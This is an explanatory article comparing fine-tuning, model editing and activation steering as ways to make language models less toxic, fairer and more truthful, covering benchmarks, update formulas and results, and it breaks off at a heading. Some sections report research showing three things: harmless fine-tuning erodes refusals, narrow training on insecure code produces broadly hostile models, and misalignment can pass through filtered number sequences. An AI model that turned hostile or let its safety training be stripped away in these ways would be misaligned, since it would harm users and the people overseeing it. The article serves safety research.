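# Model editing, supervised fine-tuning and activation intervention: three ways to make a language model less toxic, fairer or more truthful

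## What is being controlled, and where can one intervene?

Controllable generation is the practice of making a language model's text have, or lack, a chosen property, in this case toxicity, truthfulness or fairness. A pretrained model tends to do badly on all three because it has learned to continue web text, which contains insults, popular errors and stereotypes. Developers can correct the model by training it further on good examples (supervised fine-tuning), by computing a small change to a few of its internal matrices (model editing), or by altering its internal signals as it generates text (activation intervention). Most published comparisons use open models of up to about 13 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026.

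### From prompt to next word

Take an invented prompt: "The man on the bus was a complete". Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are eight. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of such layers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, write one layer as two additions:

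mid = a + Σₕ Qₕ · Att(Pₕ · a)

next = mid + FFN(mid)

Here a is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The first line describes the attention heads. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Head h uses the matrix Pₕ to reduce the stream to 128 numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens (Att), and uses Qₕ to expand the result back to 4,096 numbers. At the token "complete", some head may bring in the information that the sentence is about a man. The second line describes the feed-forward block (FFN), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. For simplicity, the notation leaves out that Att also takes in the earlier tokens' streams and that real models rescale the vectors before each step.

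After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "complete" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "stranger" gets 0.40, "idiot" 0.30 and "gentleman" 0.10, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A sampling routine picks one token and appends it to the prompt, and the computation runs again for the next token.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, which include Pₕ, Qₕ and the matrices inside the feed-forward block, are set in training and are the same for every prompt. The activations are computed anew for each prompt and include the residual stream and the outputs of the heads.

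### Where a designer can act

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes all or many of the model's weights. The developer collects example responses and trains the model further on them until it gives such responses a higher probability. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, the product of two thin matrices.

Model editing changes a few chosen weight matrices, often in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, where Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for stored facts in their 2022 method. The developer computes the change from a few examples, and the new weights then apply to every prompt.

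Activation intervention (or activation steering) leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form, the developer finds a steering vector, a direction in activation space that makes the property stronger or weaker, multiplies it by a number called the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations. A gated intervention changes the activations only when a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, detects unwanted content. Nguyen and colleagues' method, RADIANT, is a gated intervention on attention heads.

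Prompting is the baseline for all of these methods. Putting "Finish this sentence politely" in front of the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects the activations only by changing the input. Prompting requires no training and is a strong competitor.

### Toxicity

Most of these experiments count a text as toxic if Perspective API, an automatic classifier for online comments, gives it a high score. Perspective defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test on it in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, kept the first half of each as a prompt, and had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt,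 averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 small (2019) had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, meaning that about half of the prompts led to at least one toxic output in 25 tries. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. Newer open models without a correction are no better. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a toxicity probability of 99.5% for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts from another collection.

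Both metrics are easy to misread because they are based on the worst of several continuations. Toxicity probability was originally defined as the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output in 25, but Nguyen and colleagues describe theirs as the fraction of outputs that are toxic. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 3% of outputs would be toxic, but 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic output in 25. Their figures for GPT-2 Large (0.39 for the expected maximum, 0.25 for the probability) fit the original definition better. If a quarter of all outputs were toxic, almost every set of 25 would contain a toxic one and the average maximum would be above 0.5, unless the toxic outputs clustered on a few prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses 10 continuations, and the maximum of 10 scores is on average lower than the maximum of 25. It also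 reports the average over all continuations, which does not shift with the number of continuations in this way.

The classifier makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A model that stopped mentioning gay people would therefore look less toxic, which most people would not consider an improvement. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also warns that Perspective's scores may change without notice, and advises researchers to rescore old outputs before they compare a new method with published results. They will not be able to do this after December 31, 2026, when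 the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, so the paper also scores whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. The human participant's answers were true 94% of the time, and both true and informative 87% of the time. For the best model tested, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a helpful prompt, the figures were 58% and 21%.

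Later papers condense the two scores into True\*Info. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. For the unmodified Llama-7B, 22.16% times 95.47% gives about 21.15%. This product can be higher than the share of answers that are both true and informative. GPT-3's answers were true 58% of the time and informative 63% of the time (21% true and 42% false), so the product is about 37%, although only 21% of the answers were both.

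People or a model must also judge the answers. Lin and colleagues used people and offered a fine-tuned GPT-3 as a substitute, which matched the human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on models outside its training data. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-3, and Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 models instead. They report that their scores for an older method differ from the published ones, so True\*Info figures from different papers should not be ranked together.

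The multiple-choice scores are computed from the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, so they need no judge. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the total probability of the true reference answers divided by the total for all reference answers, true and false.

TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describes a simple decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without using the question, because many wrong options paraphrase or imply one another. This works only if all the options are shown together, whereas the original MC1 scores each answer separately. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They found that models performed much the same on both versions and concluded that past results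 are probably valid. Even so, *judging by the cover* finds that six surface features, including negation, hedging and word count, help to separate true from false answers in the two-option version, again without using the question. Nguyen and colleagues, like others in the field, train their intervention on some of the TruthfulQA questions and test it on the rest, so part of a gain could come from learning how the benchmark's true answers are worded.

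### Fairness

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes. An invented item in its style might read, "A teenager and a pensioner were in the phone shop. Who needed help with the settings?" The right answer is "cannot tell". A second version adds that the teenager had asked for help, which makes the teenager the right answer. The benchmark records accuracy on both versions and how often the answers lean towards the stereotype. A model that always answers "cannot tell" would get a perfect score on the first version even though it would get every item in the second version wrong.

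StereoSet offers three continuations of a context: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation than to the contradictory one. The ideal is 50, but a model that chose at random would also score 50. StereoSet therefore adds a language modelling score, the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful continuation than to the senseless one, where the ideal is 100.

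### Side effects

Suppose an overly strong intervention turns the ending "idiot who shouted at the driver" into "lamp of window Tuesday under seven". The toxicity score might fall from 0.85 to 0.03. A friendly ending, "stranger who gave me his seat", might score 0.04, so the gibberish would rank as better if toxicity were the only measure.

Researchers detect this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that a second language model assigns to each token of the output. A perplexity of 25 means that the second model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low, and the lamp sentence would score extremely high. But an output that repeats "man man man man" can also score low, because it becomes very predictable after a few words. Researchers therefore also report diversity, the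 number of different words or short word sequences divided by the length of the text.

KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, with 0 for no change. It does not distinguish wanted from unwanted changes. If an intervention lowered "idiot" from 0.30 to 0.02 in the bus example and raised all other tokens in proportion, the KL divergence from the original at that position would be about 0.58, even though the developer wanted this change. The measure is more informative on text unrelated to the target property. General-knowledge tests also check for unwanted changes. The usual one is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. A drop in the MMLU score suggests that the method has damaged abilities it should have left unchanged.

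### The claim, and the criteria for judging it

Nguyen and colleagues present activation intervention as the way to avoid two problems with model editing and supervised fine-tuning. Both methods change the weights using a limited set of texts, which, they argue, can produce "unstable representations for other text instances", and both typically need substantial computing power.

Their own experiments test only a small part of this claim. They ran supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-2 Large, the smallest model in their study, because they lacked the computing power to do more. They tested no model-editing method, arguing that editing aims to alter stored knowledge and so belongs to a different setting. For the instability, they cite a 2024 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues on whether locating a fact inside a model helps one to edit it. It is also not obvious that editing, which computes a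 change to a few matrices from a few examples, needs resources comparable to those for retraining a whole model.

A fair comparison needs more criteria than resource use and stability. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) propose eight in *From Weights to Activations* and rate a range of methods on them. In the table, + means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, − that they regularly report a limitation or drawback, and 0 that the evidence is mixed or thin. The steering column covers steering vectors computed from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

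| Criterion | What it asks | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the effect stable across repeated trials and similar inputs? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | Does it carry over to settings absent from the training data? | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Does it leave other behaviour alone? | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Are training and running cheap? | + | − | + | + |
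| Data efficiency | Do a few examples suffice? | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Can one combine several adaptations? | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can one undo or adjust it? | + | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues call these ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They based them on earlier papers, without new experiments, in an essay arguing that steering should be fully recognized as an adaptation method. Some of the ratings are open to dispute. They give LoRA a plus for composability in the appendix, but in the main text they call it challenging to combine several LoRA modules cleanly. They give full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility because it changes the weights permanently, but a developer who has kept a copy of the original model can load it again. Their comparison doesn't include model editing,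 so that method has to be judged from experiments on editing itself.

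## How does supervised fine-tuning work, and where does it fail?

Supervised fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training that corrects one kind of output can also alter others, which causes most of the method's failures.

### The loss and one gradient step

A training example consists of a prompt x and a response y, which is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response:

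L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The sum has one term per response token, and a term is large if the model gave that token a low probability. The prompt tokens do not count towards the loss.

The training program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

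θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch of 128 examples per step.

Suppose an example continues the bus prompt with "stranger", to which the model assigns a probability of 0.40. The loss for that token is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The last layer gives every token a score, which the model converts into a probability. The gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the example contains that token. The gradients are therefore −0.60 for "stranger", 0.30 for "idiot" and 0.10 for "gentleman". If one could apply a step of size 1 directly to the scores, "stranger" would rise from 0.40 to about 0.59, while "idiot" would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 and "gentleman" from 0.10 to 0.07.

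So the loss lowers the scores of both the insult and the polite alternative, since neither is the token in the example. The model learns to avoid insults in general only from many examples, in which the polite endings vary and insults never occur. A real training step is also much smaller than this one, and it changes the model's weights rather than changing the scores directly, so it also shifts predictions for other prompts.

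### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies these steps to all the weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64. An attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. One of the two starts with random numbers and the other with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. Most implementations also multiply BA by a scaling factor. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

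The low rank limits what LoRA can learn, because A reduces every input vector to r numbers and B has to build the whole change from them. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on billions of tokens of code and found that the changes to the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical LoRA. They note that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning does not find it. On a mixed collection of conversations and other tasks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at lower ranks. Making a model more polite is probably closer to this kind of training than to teaching it to program.

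### Choosing the examples

To reduce toxicity, the developer can score a large collection of texts with a classifier such as Perspective and train only on those with low scores. To make the model more truthful, the developer trains it on misleading questions paired with true answers, such as the question of whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, with the answer that it does not. To make it fairer, the developer uses examples that contradict stereotypes, or pairs of examples that differ only in the group mentioned, so that "the nurse said he was tired" appears as often as "the nurse said she was tired".

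The filter's mistakes affect what the model learns. If the classifier overestimates toxicity in African American English, the filtered collection will contain too little text in that dialect, and the fine-tuned model will be less likely to write in it. Researchers cannot detect this from the training loss, because it measures only how well the model reproduces the texts that remain.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human preferences, then trains the language model to earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, without a reward model. Ostermann and colleagues class both as fine-tuning, and many comparisons between methods use DPO as their fine-tuning baseline, so their results for "fine-tuning" may not apply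 to SFT.

### Forgetting

A network that learns something new can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Biderman and colleagues studied this in Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on code or mathematics, using either plain text (up to 20 billion tokens) or instructions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times). They used programming problems or school mathematics problems to test what it had learned. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

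| Training data | LoRA rank | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | General tests, full fine-tuning | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 256 | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 64 | 49.7% | 41.7% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, plain text | 256 | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 256 | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

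The scores for new skills and for general tests do not always come from the same point in training, so the rows show the direction of the trade-off better than its exact size. LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning when the model learned code. At rank 64 the model also learned less from the code instructions, but at rank 256 it scored 49.8% on the programming problems, matching full fine-tuning, and still forgot less. In mathematics the two methods caused about equal forgetting, and Biderman and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning can offer the better trade-off there.

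They also tried two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning on the code instructions: weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention computation during training. Neither reduced forgetting. The fully fine-tuned model also wrote fewer different solutions to the same problem than the original model, and the LoRA model fell in between. A developer who fine-tunes for politeness should therefore measure diversity as well as toxicity. It is less clear how much forgetting that developer should expect, because forgetting grew with the length of training and most collections of true answers or polite text are far smaller than the datasets used here.

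*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the same trade-off more starkly in BERT-base, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it. After the model was trained on a series of language tasks, its accuracy on the earlier ones had dropped by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Yet the final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and only 59.5% with LoRA, so LoRA must have learned less to begin with.

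LoRA does not prevent forgetting altogether. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial drop in the model's earlier abilities under ordinary LoRA and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. In simplified form, the training program minimises

L(θ) + λ · Σⱼ hⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

where θⱼ⁰ is the original value of weight j and hⱼ estimates how much the model's earlier abilities depend on it. The penalty holds important weights in place and lets the others move. A larger λ reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well or more slowly. The estimates hⱼ also require data that represent the earlier abilities, and they worked better when these data were broader. A developer therefore has to know roughly which abilities to protect.

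### Loss of earlier safety training

Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can partly undo this training even when the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

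| Model and data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Both models are old, and the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but later work has found the same kind of damage in other models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three language models that accept speech. Training on harmless audio raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% came from examples selected for their closeness to harmful ones, so it is nearer to a worst case than to an average. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026)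 describes a 2024 study on text, in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients and found that training on them degraded safety.

Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless examples may have this effect through forgetting, or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless. In the second case, training on Alpaca's instructions, which the model should follow, may make it more likely to follow any instruction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations from recent work. Safety training may affect mainly the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small share of the weights. There may also be so little of it compared with pretraining that the model quickly returns to its earlier behaviour.

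The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so the best mixture reversed a little under half of the increase.

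If safety depends on a small part of the network, developers could also freeze that part during fine-tuning. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that a small set of units is enough for this. They report that freezing these units helps the model stay safe while it learns a new task. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified safety-critical neurons in a Llama-2 chat model and froze some of them during fine-tuning on Alpaca, but this worked only when the training set had just 10 examples and more than half of the safety neurons stayed frozen. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can create new routes through the network that bypass the frozen neurons. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly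 Distinct* (2025) cites two studies in which freezing was not enough. Li and Kim choose their units differently from the *Brittleness* paper, which may account for some of the disagreement, but a developer cannot rely on freezing alone.

Penalizing drift from the original model can also protect refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a loss that keeps the model's probabilities for the first tokens of a reply close to their original values, because a reply that begins with "I cannot help" will rarely go on to give harmful instructions. For the same reason, the penalty does little once a reply has begun to comply.

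*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning weakened refusals even with LoRA, so good scores on general tests of forgetting do not guarantee that a model still refuses as it did before.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds new ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions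 unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did. For GPT-4.1 fine-tuned in the same way, the figure was about 50%.

In their control experiments, the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the examples matters as well as their content. The effect also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with openly harmful requests did not become hostile in general, whereas the insecure-code models still refused most such requests, so a developer who checks only refusals would miss the effect.

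The training data in these experiments were harmful, unlike a set of polite texts or true answers. The results are still relevant to truthfulness, because the insecure-code models also scored markedly differently from the controls on TruthfulQA. Other groups produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, so a "truthful" training set with many wrong answers could in principle do the same. Even harmless data can have unexpectedly broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated bird names were enough to shift the identity a model adopted.

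Betley and colleagues list replications of the effect in chat models from three families, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it far less often in open models. They tested 12 open models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Only 2 of the 12 became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. How common the effect appears therefore depends largely on whether one counts models that misbehave in some runs or only those that do so in every run.

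The measurements are also unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge model or threshold. According to the same work, the rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that answers badly because training has damaged it can look hostile.

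A popular explanation is that the model already has internal features for a malicious or toxic persona, and that training on insecure code strengthens them. Betley and colleagues cite researchers at OpenAI who found such a feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites evidence that separately fine-tuned models have similar directions for misalignment, and that moving activations along these directions changes the models' behaviour. One proposed reason that training would strengthen a whole persona, rather than only teach insecure code, is that the broad solution is easier for the model to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict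 how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that part of the pattern was already there. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures, and the question remains open.

Mixing good examples into the data seems to work better here than it does for refusals. In the OpenAI experiments that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before the model became misaligned. If that figure holds for other data, a few wrong answers in a truthfulness set should cause little misalignment. Further training on a small number of harmless examples also reduced the misalignment, even when they came from another subject. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*, however, a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response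 length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Stopping the training early is another option, but the evidence on it conflicts. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and found that the models started to become more misaligned than the controls after about 40 steps, while they were still improving at the coding task. They doubt that early stopping would be enough. Schreiber and Goldstein consider the problem avoidable with proper training. In their experiments with medical data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that was better aligned than others with equal task performance. All three results are compatible if early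 stopping works by leaving part of the task unlearned.

A less obvious remedy, inoculation, adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that request, as in the control experiment where the user asked for insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects findings on the limits of inoculation. Prompts can still bring out the behaviour in inoculated models, and in a test outside emergent misalignment, 2 of 6 models became more willing to comply with explicit requests for it. The paper also cites a study of three remedies used in practice, all of which made misalignment less frequent but left some that appeared only in certain contexts, including after entirely harmless prompts. Some researchers instead suppress the misaligned activations during training, which combines fine-tuning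 with activation intervention.

Filtering the training examples may not prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the experimenters made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on the insecure-code data, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though a human reader would have found nothing objectionable in them.

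## How does model editing work, and where does it fail?

Model editing aims to change a model's response to certain prompts while changing its other responses as little as possible. Researchers developed it to correct single facts, such as which city a building is in, and later adapted it to change behaviour, such as answering harmful requests.

### The feed-forward block as a store of facts

A feed-forward block turns a token's residual stream into a longer vector, called the key. It then multiplies the key by a matrix W and adds the result, called the value, to the stream. In Llama-2-7B, a key has 11,008 numbers and a value has 4,096. One can think of W as a lookup table. The name "Space Needle" produces a key, and W maps that key to a value that carries facts about the Space Needle, such as its location in Seattle.

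Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this view on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring a feed-forward block's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore edit a middle layer. Researchers disagree, however, about whether locating a fact shows where to edit it.

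### The ROME update

The ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) method needs a key k for the subject and a new value v. To get the key, the developer runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the keys at the name's last token. To get the value, the developer keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a vector that would make the model predict the new answer, such as Paris, if the block returned that vector at the same token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

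The edited matrix W′ = W + D must return v for k and should otherwise return nearly what W did. Let the columns of K be the other keys. The developer then wants to

minimise ‖DK‖² subject to Dk = v − Wk.

Meng and colleagues state the goal as fitting the stored values, which comes to the same thing if W already fits them as well as a matrix can. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives D = μkᵀC⁻¹, where C = KKᵀ and μ is a vector of multipliers. The condition Dk = v − Wk then fixes μ, and the result is

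D = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a column vector times a row vector, so the change has rank one. C is, up to a constant, the uncentred covariance of the keys, and it measures how much the model uses each direction in key space. Its inverse makes the change small in heavily used directions. Nobody can list all the keys that a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

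The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key q, the output changes by

Dq = (v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

All keys therefore move along the same line, and the overlap between q and k determines how far.

### A two-dimensional example

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The edit should send k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the formula gives

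D = [−1 0; 1 0] and W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It leaves (0, 1) alone, because that key is at right angles to k. But it sends the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), although it should still return (0.6, 0.8). This key has an overlap of 0.6 with k, so it receives 0.6 of the change. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another tower in Seattle, the edit has moved the other tower part of the way to Paris.

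The covariance can reduce this damage. Suppose the store contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The formula now sends (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.51, 0.89), which is much closer to the original. But (0, 1), which the simpler edit left unchanged, moves to about (0.64, 0.36). ROME disturbs common keys less and rare keys more, so a test on common facts can miss the damage.

A second edit can interfere with the first. In the case where C is the identity, suppose the developer notices that the first edit moved (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), and applies another to map it back to itself. The second edit succeeds, but (1, 0) now maps to (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), which undoes more than a third of the first edit. The output for (0, 1) also changes, to (0.48, 0.52).

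### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME treats the new value as an exact requirement, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of V₁, the change is

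D = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight λ, typically about 15,000. A larger λ preserves the old facts better but weakens the new ones. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to its target.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix do less harm. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, it edits layers 3 to 8. It computes how far the stream at layer 8 has to move and edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of that movement. Then it runs the model again and edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of what remains.

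Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The scores show how often GPT-J's most probable answer was right.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrased questions | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
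| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Repeated edits with ROME erased nearly all the unrelated facts and most of the new ones. Fine-tuning did better, probably because it trained on all the facts together.

### From facts to behaviour

ROME and MEMIT look up a subject's key and change the value it maps to. A developer could use them to correct factual errors one by one, such as the one about cracking knuckles. But a tendency to produce insults isn't tied to one subject, so it has no such key. If a model completes "The man on the bus was a complete" with an insult, mapping the man's key to a polite value would not prevent an insult in a similar prompt about the woman on the train.

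*CounterMoral* (2026) stays close to ROME by editing moral judgements of particular actions in GPT-2 XL. It takes the key at the last token of the phrase that describes the action. This works only if the prompt names the action, but a harmful request can run over several sentences, with its purpose hidden in a story. Other methods drop the key lookup and remove a toxic direction from the weights by projection, as *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) does, or target stereotyped associations.

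### DINM: an edit from one example

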